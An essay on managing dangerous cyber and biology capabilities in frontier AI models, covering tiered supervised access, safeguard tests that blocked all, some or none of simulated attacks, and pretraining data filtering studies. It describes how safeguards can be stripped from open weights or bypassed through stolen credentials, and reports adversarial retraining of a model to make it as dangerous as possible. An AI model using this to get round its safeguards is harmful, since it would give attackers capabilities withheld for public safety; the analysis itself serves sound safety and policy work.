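OpenAI offered the public most of its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, but held back its strongest cyber functions. On 1 September 2026 it rated Astra its first model at "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. Two days later OpenAI began giving the model to selected organisations and said paying ChatGPT users would get access within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, though OpenAI plans to loosen these limits for more users through a programme called Daybreak.

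This restricts ordinary customers less than Anthropic's approach in April, when people outside the programme could not use Mythos Preview at all. But it relies on the refusals working for every customer, whereas the April approach required Anthropic to control only a list of organisations.

It is unclear how many flaws Astra's testers have fixed, so Astra's results can't be compared with Glasswing's. The length of the testers' lead is also unknown. In October, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber ability. If that gap holds, an open-weight model with Astra's abilities would appear in March or April 2027. Z.ai's shortage of chips could delay it, and a sudden advance by another developer could bring it forward.

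### Supervised access in practice

In October 2026 Anthropic merged Glasswing into a larger Cyber Verification Program. Its generally available models block most cyber work, and security professionals can apply to have some of the blocks lifted (Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026)). Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes three tiers:

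- Defense Access is for work such as investigating break-ins and analysing malicious software. Companies, universities, open-source maintainers and some individual researchers can apply, and Anthropic aims to answer within days.
- Red Team Access adds simulated attacks on systems that the user has permission to test. Only organisations qualify, and a review may take weeks.
- Specialized Access has the fewest blocks and is for testing systems such as power grids and flight controls. Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government.

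Anthropic tested these settings with Claude Opus 5.5 on ten simulated attacks, making five attempts at each. With no special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first request. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, a success rate of 68%, almost identical to the 67.6% it achieves with no safeguards.

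At the second tier, protection comes from checking who the customer is and what they do. A dishonest employee or a stolen password could give an attacker nearly all of the model's capabilities. The test used only attacks, so it doesn't show how often the safeguards interrupt legitimate defensive work.

Supervision does let a developer respond to such abuse. Anthropic normally requires members to let it retain data so that it can look for misuse, and it can close an account or tighten the rules for a whole tier. Some organisations whose agreements bar Anthropic from storing their data are temporarily exempt, which makes any misuse by them harder to spot. The American order of June 2026 showed that the developer isn't the only one who can withdraw access.

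Researchers have less independence under supervised access than they would with published weights. Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need more than a model's answers. A host can give auditors deeper access on its own computers, but it has to build the tools and accept findings it may dislike. The host also has records of how people use the model, which nobody can collect for downloaded weights. Shevlane considered it a missed opportunity that researchers could not study how people were using GPT-3.

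None of this binds a developer that publishes weights. Anthropic can refuse to serve a criminal group, but the group can download GLM-5.3. Supervised access then withholds only the capabilities that the hosted model has and the best public model lacks, and Anthropic has to keep improving its model to stay ahead.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the weights

A developer that intends to publish a model's weights can try to make them less dangerous. Users can often remove safeguards that the developer added after the main training. Özcan and colleagues point out that well-meaning users can also weaken these safeguards by accident, and that standard tests often miss the change. Removing hazardous material from the training data is more durable, because the model never learns it.

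O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and other organisations tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They first searched the training documents for terms associated with biological threats. They then ran a classifier on the documents that contained those terms and removed the ones it marked as hazardous. Filtering added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

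They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on about 550 billion tokens, with and without the filter. The filtered models did much worse on questions about the dangerous biology and as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training.

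The filtered models could still use the missing information if somebody supplied it in a prompt, so filtering offers less protection when a model can search the web or read a user's documents. The tests measured knowledge, which is only part of what someone would need to make a weapon. GLM-5.3 has more than 40 times as many parameters as the models tested, and a model of that size might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology.

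Later studies give mixed evidence on how much a filter removes. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Anthropic's researchers reduced a model's score on questions about dangerous weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%, which removed only a third of its advantage over the 25% expected from guessing. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, had better results by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. After filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, would have needed about 7,000 times as much compute to reach the same level in medicine as without filtering. The method worked better as the models grew, though they were all small by current standards.

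OpenAI filtered some hazardous material out of the training data for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. Before the release, its staff retrained the larger model to make it as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reported that the retrained model was still less capable than OpenAI's best closed model of the time and added at most a little to the biological capabilities already available in open-weight models. OpenAI was evaluating its own product, but it tested what users could turn the model into, which matters more than how the model behaves at release.

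Filtering is much less promising for cyberattacks than for biology. Dangerous biology appears in a fairly small set of documents, but attacking software draws on the same skills as writing it. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's cyber abilities to its general strength in coding and reasoning. A developer could leave out examples of attacks, but removing the underlying skill would make the model a worse programmer, and programming is one of the main things customers pay for.

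### What developers on both sides could accept

Paying for repairs should be the easiest measure to agree on, because it doesn't restrict anyone's releases. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all signed the July letter in defence of open weights and were among Glasswing's first partners. This shows that a company can support open weights and still help defenders go first. It doesn't show that the three would hold back their own models, since joining gave them early use of a powerful tool. The money would do the most good where repairs are slowest, among volunteer maintainers and operators of old equipment.

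A short hold with a fixed end is also realistic. Z.ai voluntarily waited two weeks before publishing GLM-5.3. A hold of two or three months would be more useful if defenders could use the model in that time and had help with patches. A dissenting developer could still publish, although it might lose customers to a rival that did not wait. Some cautious developers might also accept a hold, since Toner finds that many people who call for nonproliferation really want a delay of a year or two. They would probably not accept one for a model that could help someone make a pandemic virus, because vaccines and stockpiles take much longer to prepare than patches.

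For biology, filtering is the better compromise. It is inexpensive, the weights stay open and most users lose nothing, so even a developer that considers the risk small has little reason to refuse. People who oppose any limit on scientific knowledge may still object. Vaccine researchers would lose a useful assistant, but supervised access to an unfiltered model could meet their needs.

Of these measures, dissenters are least likely to accept permanent supervision of the most capable models. It lets a few companies decide who may use them, which is what Howard and others object to. The US government also helps review applicants for Anthropic's top tier, and a Chinese developer is unlikely to stop publishing weights in favour of a system that gives the US government a say in who gets access.
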